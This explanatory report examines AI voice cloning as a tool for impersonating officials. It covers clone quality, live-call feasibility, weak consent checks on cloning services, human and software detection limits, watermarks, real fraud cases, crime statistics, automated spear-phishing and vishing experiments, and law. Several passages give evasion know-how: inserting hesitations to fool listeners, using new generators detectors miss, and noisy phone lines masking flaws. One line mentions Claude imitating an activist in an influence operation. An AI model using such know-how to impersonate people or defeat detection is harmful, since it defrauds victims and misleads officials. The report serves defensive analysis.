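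Overall, listeners thought the clones of accented speakers sounded less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers did. The difference was clear for AnyVoice and MiniMax but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones were rated less similar in general. Listeners also found clones easier to understand than real speech, especially when the speaker had an accent. Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems may have moved accented speech towards the standard, which would make it clearer but less like the original speaker.

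Speaker embeddings did not show this difference between the two groups once the researchers allowed for how much each person's real speech varied, so a developer who relied on embeddings alone could miss it. But the accented and standard speakers came from different collections of recordings, so accent may not be the only reason for the lower ratings. The researchers also excluded listeners from the same dialect regions as the accented speakers. Someone who shares the finance minister's accent might be quicker to notice that it is missing from the caller's voice.

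Individual habits of speech are also hard to copy. Sun and colleagues explain that developers train many models to keep their average error small, which pulls the generated voices towards the average speaker. These voices can sound human but lose what is particular to one person. People also let their voices creak, breathe audibly or stretch the end of a phrase only in some situations, and few systems model these habits directly. Much of the research behind this account predates the newest systems, which may copy such habits better.

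Lian and colleagues acknowledge that dots.tts is also weak on technical terms, foreign words and proper names because its training data contains too few of them. In a test of difficult pronunciation, an AI judge preferred it to an ordinary OpenAI text-to-speech model less than a fifth of the time. A caller posing as a finance minister would need to pronounce the names of colleagues and programmes correctly, because a mistake on a familiar name would be easy to notice.

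How well a system works also depends on the language. In the comparison by Lian and colleagues, MiniMax's system got 1.67% of words wrong in Arabic and dots.tts got 36.19% wrong, although the dots.tts voices were closer to the speakers. An older ElevenLabs model got more than 70% wrong in Thai and Vietnamese but under 1% in German. Some systems can also make a cloned voice speak a language that is not in the sample. When dots.tts used English recordings to produce Chinese speech, its similarity score was 0.750, about the same as the score for real Chinese recordings in the standard test, but its error rate was 10.75%.

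### Holding a live call

A voicemail is much easier to fake than a live call because the sender can write the message in advance and discard any version that sounds wrong. On a call, the impersonator has to respond within moments and cannot take back a bad answer.

Speech generation is now fast enough for a live phone call. The fastest version of dots.tts, running on a data-centre chip, produced its first sound 85 milliseconds after receiving the text. The delay fell to 54 milliseconds when it began speaking while a language model was still writing the sentence. It needed about two and a half seconds to generate ten seconds of speech. These figures cover only speech generation, the last stage of a reply. A fully automated caller must also detect that the other person has finished speaking, recognise what they said and compose an answer, and the phone network adds further delay.

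People in conversation also interrupt each other, hesitate and murmur agreement. Seed-TTS-Eval tests systems on separate sentences, so its scores don't measure how well they handle these behaviors.

Cloned voices can express emotion, but they seem to do it less well than the best stock voices. In another test used by Lian and colleagues, the AI judge preferred dots.tts to the OpenAI model on emotional passages in 72.7% of cases. That fell to 63.9% after further training to make dots.tts follow the text more accurately. Three commercial systems from Google and OpenAI, which used their own built-in voices, were preferred in 87% to 96% of cases. JD.com's system lets users insert a laugh or a sigh at a chosen point, though on a live call a person or a program would have to choose when to insert it.

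Poor recordings are less of an obstacle to voice cloning than they used to be. Xiang and colleagues trained their system to produce a clean voice from samples with echo, background noise, dropped data and the muffled sound of a phone or a covered microphone. *TTSonic* (2026) also tests cloning from noisy samples. Poor sound quality may therefore not protect an official whose only public recordings come from a noisy press conference. A bad phone line may also help an impostor by hiding some of the clone's flaws and giving him an excuse for the rest.

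Voice conversion avoids several of these problems because a person does the talking. The impostor listens, chooses his words, times his replies and supplies the emotion, while the software changes only his voice. *TTSonic* compares its own conversion with three specialised systems that can all imitate speakers who were not in their training data. Sun and colleagues report that conversion usually copies the sound of the target's voice and its average rhythm and pitch, but does not reliably reproduce an accent. The impostor would have to imitate the finance minister's accent and turns of phrase himself. Some of the most natural-sounding conversion methods are slow, which makes them harder to use live.

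A voice system cannot supply what the finance minister knows. A language model can imitate someone's public style, as Claude did with the activist in the MEK-linked operation, but public material would not reveal what the minister and his colleague agreed in private last Tuesday. An impersonator would need little of that knowledge to order a file released before noon, but could need a lot to discuss why the file matters.

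### Who can clone a voice

Anyone can download dots.tts, and its licence permits commercial use. Its developers, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, say they intend it for research and authorised purposes. They encourage users to obtain consent and to mark synthetic speech with a hidden watermark, but they cannot enforce this on someone else's computer. Cloning may not need a large model. The speech generator that Ma and colleagues built has 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 2 billion for dots.tts. It copies voices less closely than the largest systems but should run on much cheaper equipment.

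Commercial services can refuse to clone a voice without the speaker's permission, but many have not checked carefully for that permission. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of voice-cloning products from six companies. Its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four asked users only to confirm that they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Descript, for example, required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

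Academic work published since then suggests that existing recordings can still be enough to clone a voice. Yang and colleagues used recordings from speech archives to clone 40 people on three commercial services, including ElevenLabs. Tang and Groh cloned their 100 celebrities from interviews and podcasts on YouTube, with approval from an ethics board. The speakers did not have to read anything for the cloning in either study. However, neither study was designed to test consent checks, and the researchers may have had arrangements with the companies that ordinary customers don't.

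Requiring a speaker to read a new statement would stop an impostor who had only a recorded speech, unless he could fake the statement with another program. A minister cannot realistically protect herself by keeping recordings of her voice private, because her job requires her to speak in public.

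## Tests of whether listeners and software can spot a cloned voice

A deputy minister who answers a call from a clone of the finance minister's voice might become suspicious because the caller doesn't sound like the finance minister, or because he doesn't sound human. A clone can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A perfectly natural voice, for example, may still sound like the wrong person.

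In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker, without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners typically answered "same" about 80% of the time. They nearly always answered "same" for two real clips of one person, and typically did so only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices.

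Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The clones fooled people more often in Barrington's test than in VIPBench, where listeners accepted 59% of clones as the right person. Recording conditions may explain part of the difference. The speakers in Barrington's test recorded all their clips through the same web page, so each speaker's microphone and room probably stayed the same. Tang and Groh took their clips from separate interviews and podcasts, and their listeners also rejected 31% of the real pairs.

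### Telling voices apart, or just being suspicious

A listener who calls every recording fake will catch every clone, but she can't tell clones from real voices. Researchers therefore use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which compares how often she calls fakes fake with how often she says the same of real recordings:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real recordings called fake)

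The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0, 84% at about 1 and 16% at about −1. A listener who labels 84% of fakes and 16% of real recordings as fake has a d′ of 2. A listener who labels 84% of both as fake catches just as many fakes but has a d′ of 0.

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips were real or fake, with fakes from 138 systems. They compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021, which had 472 players and fakes from 13 systems. The table also includes d′, calculated from the average results of each test.

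| Test | Fakes called fake | Real recordings called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 |
| 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but have become more distrustful of real speech. The fall in d′ suggests this is only part of the explanation. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes. They caught slightly fewer, so the fakes had probably also become harder to tell from real speech. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services, compared with 75.4% of those from one older type of system. However, some of the real recordings in the 2026 game came from a collection published after 2021, and those may have sounded less natural.

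Distrust of real speech matters to officials too, because a deputy minister who suspects every urgent call may ignore a real one. This distrust does not appear in every test. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners leaned towards calling clones human, and some clones seemed more human than the people they copied.

### A score below guessing

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies, many of which found that people detected fake voices with 60% to 80% accuracy. In a more recent study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 clips from the start of imaginary scam calls. Human speakers read the scripts in half of the clips, and AI voices read the same scripts in the other half. The listeners classified only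 37.5% of the clips correctly, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as worse than guessing.

However, listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average. The listeners' d′ was about zero, so they seem to have been unable to tell the voices apart, rather than consistently getting them the wrong way round.

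We also can't generalise much from 16 clips of two AI voices and two human readers. The same listeners might have done much better with four other voices. The researchers had adjusted the AI voices to remove unnatural rhythms and exaggerated emphasis, while the human readers had to read out scripted "uhs" and "ums", which may have made the readers sound artificial. The AI voices were stock voices, so nobody had to judge whether a caller sounded like a particular person.

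In explaining their judgments, many listeners cited hesitations, breathing and emotion as signs of a human, and a smooth or flat delivery as a sign of AI. An impostor can exploit those beliefs by typing a few "ums" into the script. Many listeners were also confident when they were wrong.

In Barrington's test, people did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Their follow-up had only 30 listeners and could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. The advice would probably work less well against voice conversion, because the impostor would answer with his own natural hesitations.

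### Software that recognises speakers

Some banks use software to check whether a caller's voice matches the customer's. Tang and Groh tested whether the similarity such software measures between voices matches people's judgments. They ran 11 speech models on 9,800 pairs of recordings and compared each model's similarity scores with the share of listeners who had said the two voices were the same.

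The scores of the best model, resemblyzer, accounted for 43% of the variation in listeners' answers. Listeners disagree with one another partly by chance, so even a perfect model could have accounted for only about 70%, and resemblyzer reached 61% of that maximum. It also matched the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, slightly more often than individual listeners did, who agreed with the majority of the others 73% of the time on average.

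A model that is less accurate at identifying speakers can still predict listeners' answers just as well. Resemblyzer had an error rate of 12% at identifying the speaker, compared with less than 2% for the four most accurate models, yet it predicted listeners' answers at least as well as those models did. Tang and Groh suggest that a bank could use a model that predicts listeners' judgments to catch clones that ordinary voice recognition would accept but a person would reject. This would do little for the deputy minister, who needs help detecting clones that people accept.

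### Does it help to know the speaker?

Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas an official usually knows the person an impostor imitates. The few studies that have tested familiar voices have had mixed results.

In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), researchers cloned a professor's voice and played it to several groups. Students who knew his voice very well did best, identifying the fake 63% of the time. His colleagues identified it 27% of the time, the same as a larger group in which about two thirds did not know him, which suggests that familiarity alone is not enough. The researchers suggest that the students were also more motivated and that their IT experience may have helped.

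A famous voice may be harder to judge. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes preliminary findings in which 120 people correctly identified 63% of AI-generated clips of Donald Trump but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a YouTube presenter with a smaller following. Trump's voice may remind people of what they know and feel about him, which distracts them from how he sounds. But the comparison covers only two speakers, and Trump's clones may just have been better.

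Short test clips also give listeners little chance to notice out-of-character phrases or jokes, which might alert a longtime colleague.

### What training adds

Players in Müller and Choong's game were told after every clip whether they had been right. Their accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and it stopped improving after about 20. Practice may not explain all of this gain, because most players soon quit and the better ones may have been more likely to continue.

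Shorter training seems to help less. In *Warning* (2023), half the participants heard five examples of fake speech before the test. Sun and colleagues report that this improved detection only slightly. In a later experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them, possibly because they had not learned to use the differences their brains picked up.

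Sun and colleagues also describe a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for features such as pauses, pitch and audible breaths. Afterwards, the students were unsure less often and correctly classified more of the clips that had puzzled them. Such a course could quickly become outdated, because developers are working to make those features more realistic.

General security training did not seem to help participants in the study by Bhatti and colleagues. Those who had attended a cybersecurity programme misclassified an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

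### How detection software works

Software can also look for signs that speech is artificial. Developers train a neural network on recordings labelled "real" or "fake", and it learns which patterns in the sound distinguish them. Müller and Choong's detector has two parts. The first, trained on a large body of speech, converts a recording into lists of numbers that describe its sounds. The second uses patterns in those numbers to score how likely the recording is to be fake. The user chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech.

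Their detector classified 94.5% of the clips correctly, compared with 68.7% for the players. It was more than 99% accurate on four of the ten families of system in the game. Accuracy fell to 84.7% for diffusion systems and 83.7% for codec language models, a design that many current cloning programs use. The players still did much worse on codec language models, catching 65.9% of the fakes.

The detector may do worse on fakes from programs that were not represented in its training data. That data included public recordings, and most of the fakes in the game came from public collections, so some of the same systems may have appeared in both. Müller and Choong warn that detectors often fail on new generators. An impostor using a newly released program could therefore have an advantage until developers retrain their detectors.

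Cloned voices are harder to detect over the phone. Ordinary phone lines carry only a narrow range of frequencies, and mobile networks compress speech to save data. Both can remove small flaws that detectors rely on, and compression can also distort real voices. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that forensic experts already struggle with short, noisy and degraded recordings, and it calls the reliable detection of clones "largely unresolved". A detector's accuracy on clean recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well it would protect a ministry's phones.

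Detectors can also be worse than people at recognising real speech. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which several standard detectors flagged real recordings as fake more often than human listeners did.

### What an alarm is worth

False alarms matter because fake calls are rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fake calls but also flags 5% of real ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged call is fake:

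P(fake, given an alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

Out of a million calls, 100 are fake and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 real calls, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

A deputy minister who takes 20 calls a day would get a false alarm about once a day and a fake call about once every 500 days. She would probably start ignoring the alarms long before the fake call came. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one real call in 10,500.

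The same detector would be far more useful if she ran it only on calls that were already suspicious, such as urgent requests from unknown numbers. If one in ten of those calls were fake, then out of 1,000 the detector would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 real calls, so about 68% of its alarms would be correct. But this would not protect her from a fake call that seemed routine.

Most detection software also analyses a recording after the fact. Barrington and colleagues note that checking live calls remains technically difficult and raises serious privacy concerns, because the software would have to process everyone's speech.

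### Watermarks

A watermark is an inaudible signal that a developer adds to generated speech and that matching software can detect. Some methods build the signal into the vocoder, so everything the system generates carries it.

A good watermark would rarely appear in real speech by chance, so finding one would be much stronger evidence that a voice was artificial than an alarm from an ordinary detector. It wouldn't prove impersonation, though, because a minister who has lost her voice might legitimately use a clone of it.

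A missing watermark is only weak evidence that speech is real, because some voice-cloning programs don't add one. Barrington and colleagues point out that scammers would move to services without watermarks. They could also use a program like dots.tts, which leaves watermarking to the user. A law requiring watermarks could cover large commercial services, but it would be hard to enforce against an impostor running a modified program on their own computer. Watermarks are therefore most useful against careless impostors who use a mainstream service.

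### Listening for a fake and answering a call

In most of these tests, people knew that some of the voices might be artificial, and in several, half of the voices were. A deputy minister answering her phone has no such warning, is also listening to what the caller wants, and may be in a hurry.

Distraction alone may not make people much worse at spotting cloned voices. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a memory task, and the task did not generally make them less accurate. But the task was simple, and the participants knew they were listening for fakes. They were more accurate when they watched related news footage as they listened.

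The lack of a warning could matter more. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which what people knew in advance about possible fakes affected how well they recognised them. Suppose the deputy minister spots 60% of clones when she listens for them, but she listens for them on only one call in ten. If she never notices a clone otherwise, she will catch 6% of them.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real call. Its researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and used it in a simulated scam call to the other. The call appeared to come from the friend or relative's own number. The researchers found the combination of voice and number "highly persuasive", although seven people are too few to estimate how often it would work. The participants thought such calls would work especially well in a family emergency. The only immediate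 defence they saw was to agree on a secret word in advance, which two ministers could also do.

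## Cases and crime figures on fraud with cloned voices

In May 2026 a man in Singapore discovered that he had lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) after a video meeting with a fake prime minister. The police have described the fraud in enough detail to distinguish its use of AI from the ordinary confidence tricks also involved.

### A meeting with the prime minister

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the fraud began when the man got a WhatsApp message from an account with a profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, telling him to attend a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The scammers emailed him in the Secretary's name, from a Proton Mail address instead of a government one, asking for urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz.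 The email came with a letter, apparently signed by the prime minister, promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. They also had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

He then joined a Zoom call. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the other participants appeared to include Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and the investment company BlackRock. The supposed officials gave a briefing on the strait, and the fake prime minister ended the meeting by acknowledging his attendance. In this type of scam, someone posing as a lawyer then contacts the victim separately and persuades them to pay. The man made several transfers to a company's bank account before he became suspicious. On 14 May he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet and learned that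 he had been deceived.

The police saw signs of AI only in the meeting. The speakers' lips did not match their words, all the speech came through a single account, and the background was distorted. The police concluded that the scammers had laid "inauthentic" speech over pre-recorded video, but did not say how the scammers made the speech. MustShareNews' *Deepfakes used in scam that invited victims to fabricated Zoom call* says that the footage imitated the voices of the prime minister and another minister, but a human mimic could also have recorded the lines.

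Because the scammers used a recording, they did not need a voice clone that could hold a conversation. They could have prepared the prime minister's remark about the victim in advance, as a single sentence. If the victim had doubts afterwards, the fake lawyer could answer them by written message.

The letter and the non-disclosure agreement probably mattered at least as much as the video. The letter made the payment look safe, and the agreement gave the victim a reason not to ask anyone for advice. The police think the scammers chose business people who had dealt with officials before because they would find the invitation easier to believe. Such people may also know how to reach the real official. Confirming the request through a number or channel already known to be the official's, known as a call-back check, would have exposed this fraud before any money moved. The Singapore Police Force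 reports that in earlier cases, victims realised what had happened only when the scammers asked for more money or when they checked with the person being impersonated.

### Earlier frauds

The engineering company Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in much the same way in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but a video call with several apparent colleagues removed the doubt, and the employee made 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said that the scammers had added fake voices to existing videos of the colleagues and played the recording during the call. Like the Singapore meeting, the call shows that people will trust a convincing video, but not that an AI can keep up an impersonation under questioning.

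In two other cases the impostors used live phone calls, but the evidence that they used AI is weaker. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes told the Wall Street Journal that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He believed he was talking to the chief executive of the German parent company, and recognised his slight German accent and the melody of his voice. He refused a second payment after noticing that the promised refund had not arrived and that the latest call came from an Austrian number. The insurer believed the caller had used commercial voice software, but it published no recording or forensic analysis, so the caller may instead have been a talented mimic.

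In February 2025, callers posing as staff of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and in some cases as Crosetto himself, asked some of the country's richest business people for about €1 million to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. They promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which the police later traced to an account in the Netherlands and froze. Italian newspapers reported that the callers had probably cloned Crosetto's voice, but the investigators did not publish conclusive evidence.

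French criminals had carried out almost the same fraud a decade earlier without AI. In 2015 and 2016 they impersonated the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, by phone and, on video calls, with a silicone mask. They asked wealthy people to help pay ransoms for hostages and took more than €50 million. This kind of fraud evidently does not require a cloned voice, but voice cloning may make it more common, because a criminal no longer has to find someone who can do a good impression of a minister.

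Criminals also clone officials' voices to defraud the public. JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026) describes a scheme in South Africa in which criminals cloned the voice and image of the central bank's governor, Lesetja Kganyago, to get people to put money into fake investment platforms. Because such a scheme reaches many people, it can profit even if nearly all of them recognise the fake, whereas a criminal who targets one finance minister has far fewer chances.

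### What the crime figures count

The 2025 figures from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center are the first to separate out complaints that mention AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 AI-related complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. They accounted for nearly $893 million of the nearly $21 billion lost, or 4.3%. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to cost victims a lot with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI made the frauds more profitable.

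The table compares the FBI's figures for total losses with its figures for losses it linked to AI. The AI figures for individual crimes come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the totals for those crimes from a brochure by the FBI's complaint centre, IC3. Business email compromise means posing as an executive or supplier, usually by email, to get a company to send money.

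| Type of crime | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | Over $30 million | About 1% |

Scams that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in distress caused losses of just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that those aged 60 and over lost $352 million to AI-related fraud. That is 39% of the AI-related total, close to their 37% share of all losses, so older people do not seem to have been especially vulnerable to AI.

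In the first half of 2026, scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% from a year earlier, to 16,821, and losses fell by 17.9%, to S$410.6 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Losses to scammers posing as government officials fell by 31.7%, to S$90.8 million, and the number of scams that began with a phone call fell by almost half. These declines may suggest that cloned voices had not made phone scams much more effective, but the police and phone companies had also blocked tens of thousands of scam lines, and the numbers might have fallen further without AI.

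By contrast, losses from business email compromise nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, and cases rose from 156 to 262. These frauds target people who can authorise large payments, so they are closer to the threat facing an official than most scams are. The police mention "digital manipulation" as one method, alongside spoofed and hacked email accounts, but the figures are not broken down by method.

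INTERPOL, the international police organisation, gives a much higher estimate of AI's role, saying that AI enabled 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa (INTERPOL, 2026). OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* reports that losses have risen from $192 million to $484 million since 2024. INTERPOL attributes the rise mainly to AI-assisted scams, stolen passwords and automated social engineering.

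The 55% is not comparable with the FBI's 2.2%. A crime can involve AI without a fake voice, for example if the criminal used AI to write an email or search for targets. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (June 2026) draws on survey answers from 36 of its 49 African member countries and on data from security companies. INTERPOL also warns that many national police units lack the means to do timely forensic work or respond effectively to cases involving AI-generated content. Those units may have had to guess at AI's role in many of the crimes they reported.

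INTERPOL's other figures are even less informative about cloned voices. In a report on Asia and the South Pacific, also released in June 2026, INTERPOL (2026) says that discussion of deepfakes on criminal forums and channels grew by 600% between February and June 2024, which measures criminals' interest rather than their success. According to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*, reported fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, but that covers all kinds of fraud. UK Finance, which represents British banks, classifies payment scams by the story the victim was told, such as a fake request from a chief executive, so its categories do not separate cloned voices from other impersonations.

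INTERPOL (2026) also said in March that AI-enhanced fraud was 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had published the same figure in January. It compared two groups of cryptocurrency scams: those whose operators had paid AI suppliers and those with no such link. If INTERPOL's figure comes from that comparison, it does not show that AI caused the difference, since bigger and richer criminal groups are more likely to buy AI tools.

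Security companies' totals need similar caution. Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and software to detect it, put losses from deepfake fraud at more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. No independent body has verified that total, and the company benefits if customers think the problem is large.

### Why AI is hard to count

The FBI's count of AI-related fraud depends on what victims mention, and victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Someone deceived by a good clone of a finance minister's voice may report an ordinary phone scam. The FBI says its AI figures could be too low, but they could also be too high if victims blame AI for calls from skilled mimics.

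Suppose that 100 of 1,000 phone frauds use a cloned voice, and that victims are as accurate as the listeners who caught 61% of clones but also called 33% of real voices fake. They would correctly report 61 clones and wrongly report 297 human callers. The official count would be 358, more than three times the true number. Real victims usually aren't listening for fakes, so they would probably make fewer false reports and miss more clones, and the count could be too high or too low.

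Singapore's police have no count of deepfake cases for 2024 or 2026, so the rate of growth is unknown. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Number of Scams Perpetuated Through Deepfake Video and Images* (2024) said that police did not track such cases but that the number was "not high". In the ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), the minister told parliament that identifying AI-generated content typically takes detailed forensic work, which an investigation may not need and which may be inconclusive.

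A better method would be to estimate how many frauds used cloned voices from a random sample of cases with recordings. Most phone calls aren't recorded, though, and victims who save a recording may differ from those who don't.

### Experiments with simulated scams

Crime figures leave out most of the people who hung up, so they can't show how often a scam works. Researchers can measure that by sending simulated scams to people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tried to get 101 people to click a link in an email. The click rate was 12% for a generic scam email, 54% for emails that a human expert had tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails from an AI that had researched the recipient by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

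With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable gap between AI and the expert in either direction. It does suggest that a criminal can get much of the benefit of an expert without paying for one, but clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money.

Phone calls are closer to the Crosetto case. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a program that could hold a phone conversation. They used it to call 240 people playing employees of an imaginary company and try to get confidential information out of them. About half gave something away, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. But the secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and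 the researchers did not compare the program with human callers.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human operators, though in text conversations modelled on romance scams. Participants did not know which of their contacts was an AI. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human operators'. The study was small and the requests were harmless, but it suggests that AI's advantage over human persuaders may extend to gaining someone's trust over time.

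None of these three experiments used the cloned voice of someone the target knew, so they don't show how much difference such a voice makes. A direct test would compare the same script in a familiar cloned voice, a stranger's voice and a human mimic's voice. Consent makes this difficult because people who expect a fake call will be more suspicious. Researchers could get permission months in advance without saying when the call would come.

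Singapore has already used simulated calls on a larger scale to teach people to protect themselves. Between March and August 2026, automated callers used scripts from real scams by fake officials, and close to 5,000 people had taken part by late August. A similar exercise could also serve as an experiment if the organisers randomly assigned participants to different voices and recorded who complied.

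### The law on cloned voices

Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses a cloned voice. In the United States, anyone who poses as a federal official to obtain money risks up to three years in prison. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also let the agency seek refunds and civil penalties from people who pose as a business or government body.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent. It is less clear how the ruling applies to an impostor who speaks live through voice-conversion software. The Supreme Court also decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not accept the commission's reading of that law, so a judge could take a different view of cloned voices.

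The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which people who use deepfakes professionally must disclose them. The rule may help with advertisers and campaigns, but a criminal posing as a finance minister will not comply with it.

Singapore has put more pressure on the services that scammers use. Under its Online Criminal Harms Act, police can order an online service to block suspected scam content whether or not AI produced it, so they don't have to prove that a voice was cloned. On 17 August 2026 the government issued new codes of practice that require designated messaging and video-conferencing services to add safeguards against scams. It has also proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that do not comply. Most of the scammers are overseas and hard to arrest, but on 9 May, five days before the S$4.9 million fraud came to light, police charged three people with suspected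 SIM card offences linked to earlier scams of the same kind.

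## Impersonation attempts against officials

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and used it to impersonate the US Secretary of State. The State Department described the attempt in a cable to its embassies and consulates on 3 July, and journalists soon obtained a copy. According to TRT World's *Rubio impersonator said to have used AI to contact foreign ministers*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, and one person got a text message inviting them to talk on Signal.

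The cable said that the impostor probably wanted "access to information or accounts" but did not name a suspect. Observador's *Utilizou inteligência artificial para se fazer passar por Marco Rubio* (2025) reports that the department did not reveal what the messages said or who received them. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated," according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*. Outsiders cannot check this assessment because they don't know what the impostor asked for.

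The impostor left voicemails, which avoided the difficulties of a live call. Signal was a believable channel because Trump administration officials relied on it heavily for confidential conversations, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*. Rubio said that he deals with foreign counterparts through official channels to avoid this risk (The Star's *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators* (2025)). A foreign minister who knew that would have had good reason to doubt the message, even if the voice sounded just like Rubio's.

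### Two impersonations of Susie Wiles

A few weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that someone was posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in texts and calls to politicians and business executives. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. Some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, but the calls did not come from her number (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

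The impostor used Wiles's stolen contacts to find targets but couldn't imitate her writing. Some targets believed the requests at first. The impostor asked one legislator for a list of people the president might pardon. AlterNet's *Trump's top aide had her phone hacked* reports that others became suspicious because the messages were stiff and ungrammatical, and because the supposed chief of staff asked for a cash transfer.

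In August 2026 it emerged that Andy Burnham, who had become Britain's prime minister in July, had also exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles. They communicated only in writing, according to CBS News' *U.K. Prime Minister Andy Burnham exchanged messages*, and officials called the messages insignificant. The exchange began before he took office and continued afterwards (ThePrint's *Andy Burnham was texting a fake Trump chief of staff* (2026)). Burnham had not first checked that the contact was genuine, according to other reports cited in 444's *A brit miniszterelnök egy magát Trump kabinetfőnökének kiadó emberrel csetelt* (2026), but he later became suspicious and reported it.

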